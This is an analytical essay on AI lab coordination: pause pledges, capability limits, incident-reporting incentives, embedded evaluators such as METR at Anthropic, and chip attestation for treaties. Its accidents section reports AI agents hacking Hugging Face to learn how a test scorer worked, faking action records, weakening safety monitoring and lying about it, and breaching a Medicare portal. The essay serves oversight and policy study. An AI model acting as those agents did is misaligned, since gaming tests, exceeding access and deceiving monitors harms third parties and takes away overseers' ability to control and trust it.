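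Häggström objects mainly to the condition attached to the longer wait. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. A company that followed this principle wouldn't need to trust anyone, so its restraint would survive the removal test. But Amodei doesn't accept the premise. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that stopping would let authoritarian states get there first. Whether 14 days is absurdly short therefore depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, which can't be worked out from the pledge arithmetic.

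Anthropic's embedded evaluators are best placed to notice a breach of the 14-day wait, since they could ask which model the company's researchers were using. They might have more trouble with the wait's definition, which covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Anthropic could avoid the wait by deciding that a new model was only a small improvement. No other company has promised to wait.

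### A limit on how capable models may be

OpenAI's leaders preferred to limit capability itself. Pachocki first proposed shared limits in an essay of 22 November, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore proposed that companies agree how far AI may exceed human abilities, show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and loosen the limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

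Pachocki suggested defining the limit by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A series of limits would have to fit within that small range, so companies would have to measure perplexity very precisely.

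Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss figures and pointed out that companies' figures aren't comparable because each tests its models on its own private code. He also argued that loss doesn't capture much of what matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan warned that if companies capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

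His objection to the separate scales also applies to the pledge. A company whose loss was about to cross the limit could switch to code that is harder to predict, which would raise its loss again without any change in the model. Rivals couldn't check for this, because the test works only if the code stays private. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, while Kaplan suggested embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could at least confirm that a company had used the same test throughout.

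OpenAI promised to do little on its own. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make that commitment. But they left the companies to agree on the limits, so the limits wouldn't bind a company that didn't sign.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, which Gao had said no company was willing to do. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Altman and Brockman later said the September pause came "at a real competitive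 cost".

These pauses show that a company can stop alone despite competition. OpenAI stopped during a close race, even though no rival had agreed to stop with it. The September pause also covered its best models, which a company trying only to look responsible would have been reluctant to include.

They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for the sake of a pledge. OpenAI had its own reasons to pause. Another escape could have brought lawsuits, new laws or a loss of customers, so stopping alone was probably worth more to it at that moment than carrying on. It was repairing its own systems and could start again once it was satisfied, without waiting for anyone else. It also kept selling, and Basu describes the large set of new products it presented at its developer conference on 29 September, in the middle of the pause.

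The length matters as well. The payoff of 0 for keeping a pledge alone suits a long pause, in which the loyal company may lose its place in the market. A company that keeps a two-week pledge alone loses much less. If we raise that payoff from 0 to 1.5 and leave the others as they were, keeping the pledge pays if

4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 1/3.

With six companies, each would have to be about 80% sure of each of the others instead of 92%. Companies that don't trust one another could therefore start with short pauses and renew them, and each round would give them some evidence about who keeps their word. The drawback, which Gould and Bostock also found in the waiting period, is that promises requiring the least trust tend to gain the least time.

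### Antitrust law and China

Even companies that trust one another may not be legally free to agree to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay better products could look very much like such an agreement. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers for forbidding its members to compete on price, even though the society argued that such competition would lead to dangerous work.

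Under competition law, agreeing on safety tests is much less risky than agreeing on a release date, and a company may decide on its own to slow down. The law therefore pushes companies towards separate, parallel promises. Each company can hope the others will follow but can't make them sign anything, and this form of agreement depends most on participants believing in it.

Competition from China sets a different limit. A slowdown within one country can't delay its companies' work by more than their lead over foreign competitors, unless the country is willing to fall behind. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and the Chinese companies continue at full speed. If the American companies work at half speed, their lead lasts twelve months, during which they do six months' work, so they are delayed by six months. If they stop completely, their lead lasts six months,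 and the delay is again six months.

Lifland wants AI development slowed for many years and concludes that the United States probably can't manage that without an agreement with China. He would use an early pause partly to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei also wants international coordination, but alongside controls on exports to China. He welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to slow China down.

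The arithmetic somewhat understates the available time if Chinese companies learn from American models, because a slower leader gives them less to copy. But the extra time wouldn't turn a lead of months into the years that Lifland thinks necessary.

### How far a pledge resembles a bank

In a bank run, many depositors who can't consult one another draw on a limited amount of money that the first to arrive can exhaust. A pledge among six companies differs in both respects. The heads of the companies can talk to one another, and on 29 September they or their deputies sat at the same table. But each company is a sixth of the agreement, so a single departure can do as much damage as thousands of small depositors leaving a bank.

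Panic is less likely than in a bank run because companies aren't drawing on a fixed pot. In Diamond's example, the last 22 depositors in the queue get nothing. A company that leaves a pledge late can still race. If a rival restarts training and the company follows three weeks later, it is about three weeks behind. Checking a rumour before acting on it is therefore much less risky for a company than for a depositor.

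This could change as AI does more of the work of developing AI. A company with a three-week lead could use its better model to speed up its research and extend the lead to six weeks. Leaving first would then give a larger advantage, and each company would have more reason to act on a rumour. Gould and Bostock's estimates suggest that the effect is still modest, since in their model a company without its newest AI loses only part of the time it waits.

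Broken pledges are also harder to see than a bank run. Depositors can see a queue, or at least hear about it, but when a company breaks its pledge in secret, its rivals have nothing to react to and may keep theirs. This makes gradual erosion over years more likely than a sudden rush to abandon the agreement. One company might decide that its new model doesn't really advance the frontier, so the waiting period doesn't apply. Another might give its auditor less access than the auditor asked for. Their rivals might then find out and take similar liberties, with no step serious enough for anyone to declare the agreement over.

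Companies can renew a broken pledge more easily than a failed bank can reopen. A bank facing a run has to sell investments at low prices and can't buy them back at those prices once depositors calm down. Companies that abandon a pledge in March could sign another in June, unless one of them has used those months to train the model the pledge was meant to delay.

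## Companies reporting on their own risks and accidents

When a company breaks a pledge in secret or briefly loses control of a model, its own staff are usually the first to know, and outsiders may never find out. Several laws and voluntary schemes therefore call for companies to report on themselves. Whether companies do so honestly depends on how they expect others to react and whether their rivals report too.

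### When honesty pays

Suppose that reporting an accident does a company damage *d*, through lost customers, lawsuits and bad press. If the company hides the accident, someone finds out with probability *q*, and the company then suffers the same damage plus a penalty *F* for hiding it. Reporting is the better choice if

*d* < *q*(*d* + *F*).

Suppose a hidden accident has a 20% chance of being discovered, and discovery brings a penalty of 40 on top of the damage from the accident becoming known. A company that reports alone looks uniquely careless, so that damage might be 30. Its expected loss from hiding is 0.2 × (30 + 40) = 14, which is less than 30, so it hides. If every company reports, accidents look routine and the damage might be only 5. The expected loss from hiding is then 0.2 × (5 + 40) = 9, which is more than 5, so the company reports. Universal hiding and universal reporting are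 therefore both equilibria.

Rearranging the condition gives *d* < *qF*/(1 − *q*), where the right-hand side is 10 in this example. If the damage falls evenly from 30 to 5 as more rivals report, it reaches 10 when 80% of them do. A company with five rivals would wait until at least four were reporting. This helps explain how an industry can stay silent even if every company in it would prefer openness.

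| Chance of discovery | Company reports if damage is below | If it would report alone (damage 30) | If all the others report (damage 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | Hides | Hides |
| 20% | 10 | Hides | Reports |
| 50% | 40 | Reports | Reports |

Expectations about rivals matter only in the middle row. A higher penalty could also lead a company to report alone, but at a 20% chance of discovery it would have to exceed 120.

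Reporting an alarming accident might do a company damage of 50 even if everyone reports, so a company facing a 20% chance of discovery would hide it. Regulators could then receive plenty of reports about small accidents and very few about the ones they most need to know about.

### Banks that paid to look healthy

Banks face a similar choice at the discount window, where the US Federal Reserve lends to banks that need cash quickly. A bank that borrows there may reveal that it is short of money. *Discount window stigma during the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2015) found that banks would pay about 0.44 percentage points more in annual interest to borrow elsewhere, and 1.26 points more after Lehman's bankruptcy.

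In August 2007 four large American banks tried to remove the stigma by each borrowing $500 million from the discount window and announcing it. But everyone knew they could borrow elsewhere, so their example did little for a bank that needed the money. *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) shows with more recent data that the stigma has outlasted the crisis.

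The Federal Reserve had more success with the Term Auction Facility, opened in December 2007, than with its discount window. *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies* (Hu and Zhang, 2018) notes that banks used the facility actively although it had the same borrowing requirements as the window. One likely reason is that many banks bid at the same time and then waited days for the money. A bank about to fail couldn't wait, so other banks had less reason to suspect that the bidders were in trouble. AI regulators could apply the same idea by requiring every developer to file an accident report on the same day each quarter, even if it had nothing to report.

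LIBOR, an interest rate used in loans and other contracts around the world, depended on banks' statements about themselves. Each working day, 16 large banks stated the rate at which they thought they could borrow dollars. The administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest figures, averaged the other eight, and published every bank's figure alongside the result.

Suppose all 16 banks could borrow at 5%, but 15 of them report 4.7%. If the last bank reports 5%, the administrator discards its figure and LIBOR is still 4.7%. Anyone can also see that the honest bank reported the highest borrowing cost. In September 2007, journalists asked why Barclays's figures were so high, and its managers told staff to submit lower ones to avoid putting the bank's "head above the parapet". Barclays traders had also asked for false figures to profit from their own bets. In 2012 the bank paid American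 and British authorities about $450 million.

Banks could understate their costs because they were making few loans of this kind during the crisis, which left little to check their statements against. Regulators eventually stopped relying on the statements. The banks submitted their last dollar figures in June 2023, and most new contracts now use SOFR, a rate calculated from records of overnight loans worth more than a trillion dollars a day. These records don't depend on banks' honesty about themselves. But government debt secures the loans, so SOFR reveals little about how risky banks look to one another, which LIBOR was supposed to measure. AI companies' logs have a similar limit, since they can show what a model did but not whether the staff thought it was dangerous.

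### How aviation made reporting safer

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it has learned, and has received well over two million reports.

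The FAA also offers limited immunity. It won't fine a pilot or suspend a licence for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. Crimes and actual accidents don't qualify. In the reporting arithmetic, immunity reduces the damage from reporting but not from hiding. If it removed 20 of the lone company's 30 units of damage, the company would suffer 10 units from reporting and still 14 from hiding, so it would report even if nobody else did.

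The scheme would be harder to copy for AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only about half a dozen frontier developers, and a description of an unusual accident might identify the company. A regulator also can't protect a company from its customers' anger. The scheme would probably work best for near misses, which do less damage to a company's reputation, and for reports by individual employees, who are easier to hide than their employers.

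### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far relied mainly on duties and deadlines. The White House accord encourages audits, but the binding rules come from two American states and the European Union.

| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents": death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
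| New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027 | Similar safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and possible remedies | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

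A voluntary EU code of practice makes the last deadline more precise. Developers that sign it should send a first report within 2 days of learning that their model was involved in serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It exempts accident reports from its public records law, which is a small step towards the aviation approach because a company can tell the state about an accident without telling its customers.

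These duties make reporting less dependent on what rivals do, but only if a company might be caught breaking them. California's definition also doesn't obviously cover an AI agent that breaks into another organisation's website without injuring anyone. And a deadline that starts when a company discovers an accident gives it no reason to look harder for one.

### The accidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 severely tested voluntary openness. OpenAI had been testing whether AI agents could exploit flaws in software, and some of them broke into the platform. OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message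 board that OpenAI hadn't expected them to create. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Outsiders could hardly have discovered this without OpenAI's help. The company gave the investigators over a thousand full records of agents' actions and reasoning. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice to fill gaps, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

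OpenAI also chose the dates the team could examine and set the scope, which excluded its own investigation, its planned fixes and a later intrusion into its systems. It could redact any non-public information, and it allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

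In a footnote, METR wrote that it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future accidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its main conclusions, but the footnote shows that investigators who depend on invitations have a reason to be gentle even if nobody asks them to be.

METR found that agents had successfully faked parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, making it look as if they had run different commands. The faking was small in scale, but replacing companies' statements with automatic records, as regulators did with LIBOR, works less well if the AI system can alter the records.

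By 16 October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

This disclosure could be the start of a general habit of reporting, but there is a less encouraging explanation. After the attack on Hugging Face, people already knew that OpenAI had trouble controlling its agents, so reporting one more case did little damage. A company with a cleaner reputation has more to lose. Amodei wrote in September that every developer should act as if the attack had happened to it, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Statements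 like that make it easier for the next company to be honest. California's decision in November to sue OpenAI over the attack may make it harder, although a state can hardly promise never to sue a company that reports its own accidents.

Disclosure went much worse when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Three months is far longer than any fixed deadline in the American and European rules, but none of those rules requires a company to tell the Australian government about an incident.

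Reporting between rival states is harder still. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents, but a hotline only makes it easier for a government to share what it already wants to share. In April 1986 the Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, states had agreed on a convention for early notification of nuclear accidents. Radiation crosses borders and instruments can measure it, so governments had some chance of catching one another hiding an accident. A model that escapes its controls inside a company's data centre may leave nothing for a foreign government to detect. A hotline would therefore be most useful once an accident has spread, when both governments want to prevent a misunderstanding and neither can keep the accident secret.

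### Evaluators inside the company

Putting outsiders where accidents happen also raises the chance of discovery. In the earlier example, raising that chance from 20% to 50% would make a company report regardless of what its rivals did. In September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, whose main advantage is that they would make discovery more likely.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company had begun to give METR staff employee-like access. The six METR staff members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

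According to an Anthropic statement quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the company can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. Under the same terms, METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Under the older terms, Anthropic could veto a review altogether, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions to their review.

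Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees.

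Gyges is right about who can end the arrangement, and this is its biggest weakness. The complaint about closeness is less convincing as a prediction of what METR will publish. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions were too coarse. METR also depends on AI companies much more for access than for money, since it doesn't take payment from them for its assessments and in August announced about $71 million in new funding commitments.

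Access can also lose its value if people stop using it. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model trust as a decision to check less often to save the cost of checking. Suppose a developer earns 10 per round when people use its product, safety costs it 3, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 2. If users never check, a safe product brings in 7 and an unsafe one 8. If they check and leave an unsafe developer after the first of ten rounds, the unsafe product averages only 0.8 per round, so the safe one is more profitable. But users who see nothing go wrong for long enough may stop checking, and then the unsafe product becomes more profitable again.

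Raising the penalty to 4 solves this part of the problem, because an unsafe product then earns only 6 even if users never check. In the model, safe and widely used AI lasts only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and the burden of checking is low enough for users to check at least occasionally. The model assumes that a developer always receives the penalty when people use its unsafe product. A real regulator would first have to find out that the product was unsafe, so it would also need inspectors.

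### What METR could and could not establish about Anthropic

With Anthropic's consent, METR inspected its work from August to October and saw a private version of a public claim that was less certain than the public one. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

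The public statement wasn't false, but twice the normal rate was part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research, so it mattered whether the company was just below that rate or possibly above it. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference in confidence. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main benchmark analysis produced a speedup of 1.9 times, other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.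 METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence redacted, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks, but not their contents. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. METR had started work two months before that announcement, so the broader terms may reflect an earlier agreement. If future assessments under the new terms contain just as many redactions, the categories aren't very narrow.

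Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other developers how to speed up their AI research. But a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything important about its progress, and outsiders can't tell whether a redaction is necessary or just convenient. A government body that could read the evidence without publishing it would avoid this problem, much as NASA does for pilots.

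Cotra, one of the METR staff members who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. A bank examiner can compare a bank's accounts with established rules, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what the evidence means. Other researchers can't improve on that judgement if they can't see the evidence. This is a good argument for publishing evidence about risk, but a weaker one for publishing trade secrets about how to train models faster.

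Anthropic also controlled what METR examined. It could decline individual requests for information, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which would have been a useful test of Anthropic's promise to put more effort into safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could tell the public about this, but it had no power to complete the check.

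## Chips that certify how they are being used

METR depended on Anthropic for figures on how the company used its computing power. If chips kept signed records of their own work, inspectors would depend less on what a company chose to share. Rival states trust each other even less than companies do, which is why many proposals for international AI agreements include such records.

Attestation, the underlying technique, is already in use. A customer who rents a chip can check the chip's signed statement about its hardware and software before sending it private data. An agreement between states would be a much harder test. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a chip's designer, manufacturer and owner might all be helping their government deceive the inspectors, whereas in ordinary computer security users can usually trust at least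 one of them.

### From a secret key to a signed report

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes an attestation report as tying a measurement of the running software to a particular device. The process has five steps:

1. The maker puts a secret key in each chip and records a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce the chip's signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.
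2. When the chip starts, it computes a *measurement* of the software it loads. This is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, because changing even one line of the software produces a different string.
3. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the measurement together. Nobody could have prepared this signature before the inspector chose the number, so the inspector knows it is new.
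4. The inspector finds the chip's public key in the maker's records, checks the signature, and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
5. Whoever relies on the result, such as another state, decides what to do about it.

This shows which software the chip loaded, but not what the software then did. Baker and colleagues describe two features that could help. *Secure boot* stops a chip from running unapproved system software, so the approved software could log every job and have the chip sign the log. *Confidential computing* lets an inspector run an agreed test on a company's model without seeing the model. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic.

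### What an agreement would count

Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, so an agreement can set a numerical limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Companies have already passed the proposed limit: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 outside monitored sites.

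The 16-chip limit makes sense once we work out how long a banned run would take. Suppose each chip manages 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly half of an H100's maximum:

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days |

Inspectors would also need to check the total amount of computing declared. At the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips can do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the declared jobs add up to 92% of that, the missing 8% is enough for a banned run. Inspectors therefore need a total that is accurate to within a few per cent, and they need to know how often chips stand idle.

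*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers whose positions are known. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 km away. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The research centre CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen but not neighbouring buildings.

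### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves only that something with the chip's secret key signed the measurement after the inspector sent the random number. The parties need other reasons to believe anything more about how the chip is being used.

Participants have to believe that the keys are safe, because anyone with a copy of a key can sign a false report, and could answer a location check from a computer near the trusted server. Baker and colleagues report that researchers, some working alone on small budgets, have broken the protected hardware in several leading companies' commercial processors. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that chips would also need replacing if the cryptographic method built into them became obsolete.

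The parties also have to believe that the maker is honest. A maker could keep copies of the keys or add keys to its records that belong to no chip. This is especially awkward between the United States and China, since Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's records and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's. Baker and colleagues suggest that makers could disclose their designs and inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips to check that they match. But makers would have to reveal valuable secrets, and checking a design as complicated as an AI chip's is an unsolved problem.

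Every important chip must be covered too. Perfect reports from 99% of a country's chips reveal nothing about the other 1%.

Finally, someone has to be willing to act on a bad report. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses, from asking for an explanation to demanding that a data centre pause or imposing partial penalties. States may hesitate because faulty equipment can also give an honest member a bad report. Suppose other members think there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating. If cheats fail the check 99% of the time and honest members fail it 1% of the time, a bad report raises that chance to about 92%. A member that doesn't want a confrontation can still cite the 8% chance that the state is honest.

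### How much a clean report is worth

A clean report is reassuring only if a cheat would struggle to get one. Let *s* be the suspicion before the report and *e* the probability that a cheat would get a clean report anyway. If honest members always get clean reports, the suspicion afterwards is

*se* / (*se* + 1 − *s*).

With an initial suspicion of 10%, this gives:

| Chance that a cheat gets a clean report | Suspicion after a clean report |
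|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

Suppose members who trusted the chips at the 1% level learn that any cheat would have about an even chance of holding the secret keys. The same clean report now leaves them with a suspicion of about 5%, nearly fifty times as high as before, even if nobody has cheated.

A cheat with the keys passes every time, so a year of clean monthly reports is worth little more than one. If the cheat instead had an independent 50% chance of passing each month, twelve clean reports would reduce the suspicion to about 0.003%. If the keys may have leaked two years ago, members also have to discount every report since then, including those that persuaded them to stay.

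This can be enough to end an agreement. In the earlier example of a pledge among six companies, a company that would get 3.5 by breaking the pledge alone had to be about 96% sure that each of the others would keep it. Six states with the same payoffs would stay in an agreement while each was 99.9% sure of each other state, but would leave once that fell to 95%. Each would also know that the others had made the same calculation, which would give it another reason to leave.

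The Dutch company DigiNotar lost its customers' trust even faster. It signed certificates that web browsers used to confirm a website was genuine. At the end of August 2011, the public learned that false certificates were circulating in its name. Within days, browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted signers. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates for its own websites, withdrew its trust on 3 September and took over running the company's systems. By 20 September, DigiNotar was bankrupt. Most of its certificates were genuine, but nobody could produce a complete list of the false ones, so browsers had to reject every certificate it had signed.

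The web itself recovered quickly because website owners could buy new certificates from other companies. The owner of an AI chip couldn't replace a compromised built-in key so easily. If the members of an agreement lost faith in one maker's keys, they might have to go without attestation from those chips for years.

### Checking the chips from outside

Later proposals therefore rely less on the chip. Much of this work builds on a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University. Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, while the developer records the data and code used. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips and rerun short pieces of the training to see whether the results matched. States would also track chips from the factory onwards.

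Random sampling makes this practical. If 1% of the chips in a large data centre took part in a banned run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might be able to fake the records of a training run that never happened, so inspectors would need further tests to detect the fakes.

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEGs, move the checks into a separate device attached to the AI chips. The device can be much simpler than an AI chip, and both sides can examine its design. It can also be fitted to some existing chips. Early versions of the proposal put a whole server in a tamper-proof case and made it refuse any work that broke the rules. Later versions focused more on recording the data that chips exchange.

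A server that blocks forbidden work comes closer than the other designs to passing the removal test. If it needs a new licence every month, it will slow down or stop without one, even if the members no longer trust one another. But whoever issues the licences can also switch off a rival's AI industry, so a state that fears this won't install the device. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. That makes abuse less likely, but enforcement then depends on the parties continuing to work together.

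Baker and colleagues combine these ideas into six layers of verification, listed first in the table. They treat other sources, such as satellite images, only as useful additions, because a determined state could evade each of them.

| Way of checking | Needs the inspected party's cooperation? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Yes | Engineers may be unable to repair flaws |
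| Devices that record data passing between chips | Yes | The strongest versions require new hardware |
| Sensors on the chips, such as power meters | Yes | The readings leave a margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Mostly | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | Staff may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence work, including informants | No | Other states can't easily check the findings |
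| Satellite images | No | They can miss small or disguised sites |
| A site's total power use | Not if outsiders can measure it or get utility records | Other industries use a lot of power too |
| Chip sales records | Not if foreign makers and dealers supply them | They may show who owns a chip but not where it is |

The methods that need no cooperation are the least precise, but they matter most after confidence collapses. A state that quits an agreement can expel inspectors and disconnect sensors, but it can't stop satellites from photographing its data centres or erase a foreign chipmaker's sales records.

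They also make a collapse less likely. In the earlier case, where a cheat has an even chance of passing the chip check, suspicion falls from 5.3% to about 1.1% if intelligence agencies working independently find nothing and would have missed one cheat in five. If they would have missed four in five, it falls only to 4.3%, so the benefit depends on how good the agencies are.

Informants are most useful when many people know the secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is about 94%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. Whistleblower protection can raise each person's chance of reporting, but as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will know about violations they could report.

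### Finding undeclared compute

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to discover. Suppose they would catch 99% of false reports about declared chips but only 40% of hidden data centres. The state would then build a hidden data centre, and better attestation of declared chips would not help inspectors find it. The main limit on what signed reports can achieve is therefore *undeclared compute*, meaning AI chips that a party owns or uses without telling the others.

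Researchers have concentrated on monitoring known sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, offers a way to collect raw evidence of what chips in a known data centre have done, but explicitly excludes undeclared compute. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focused more on policing monitored sites than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

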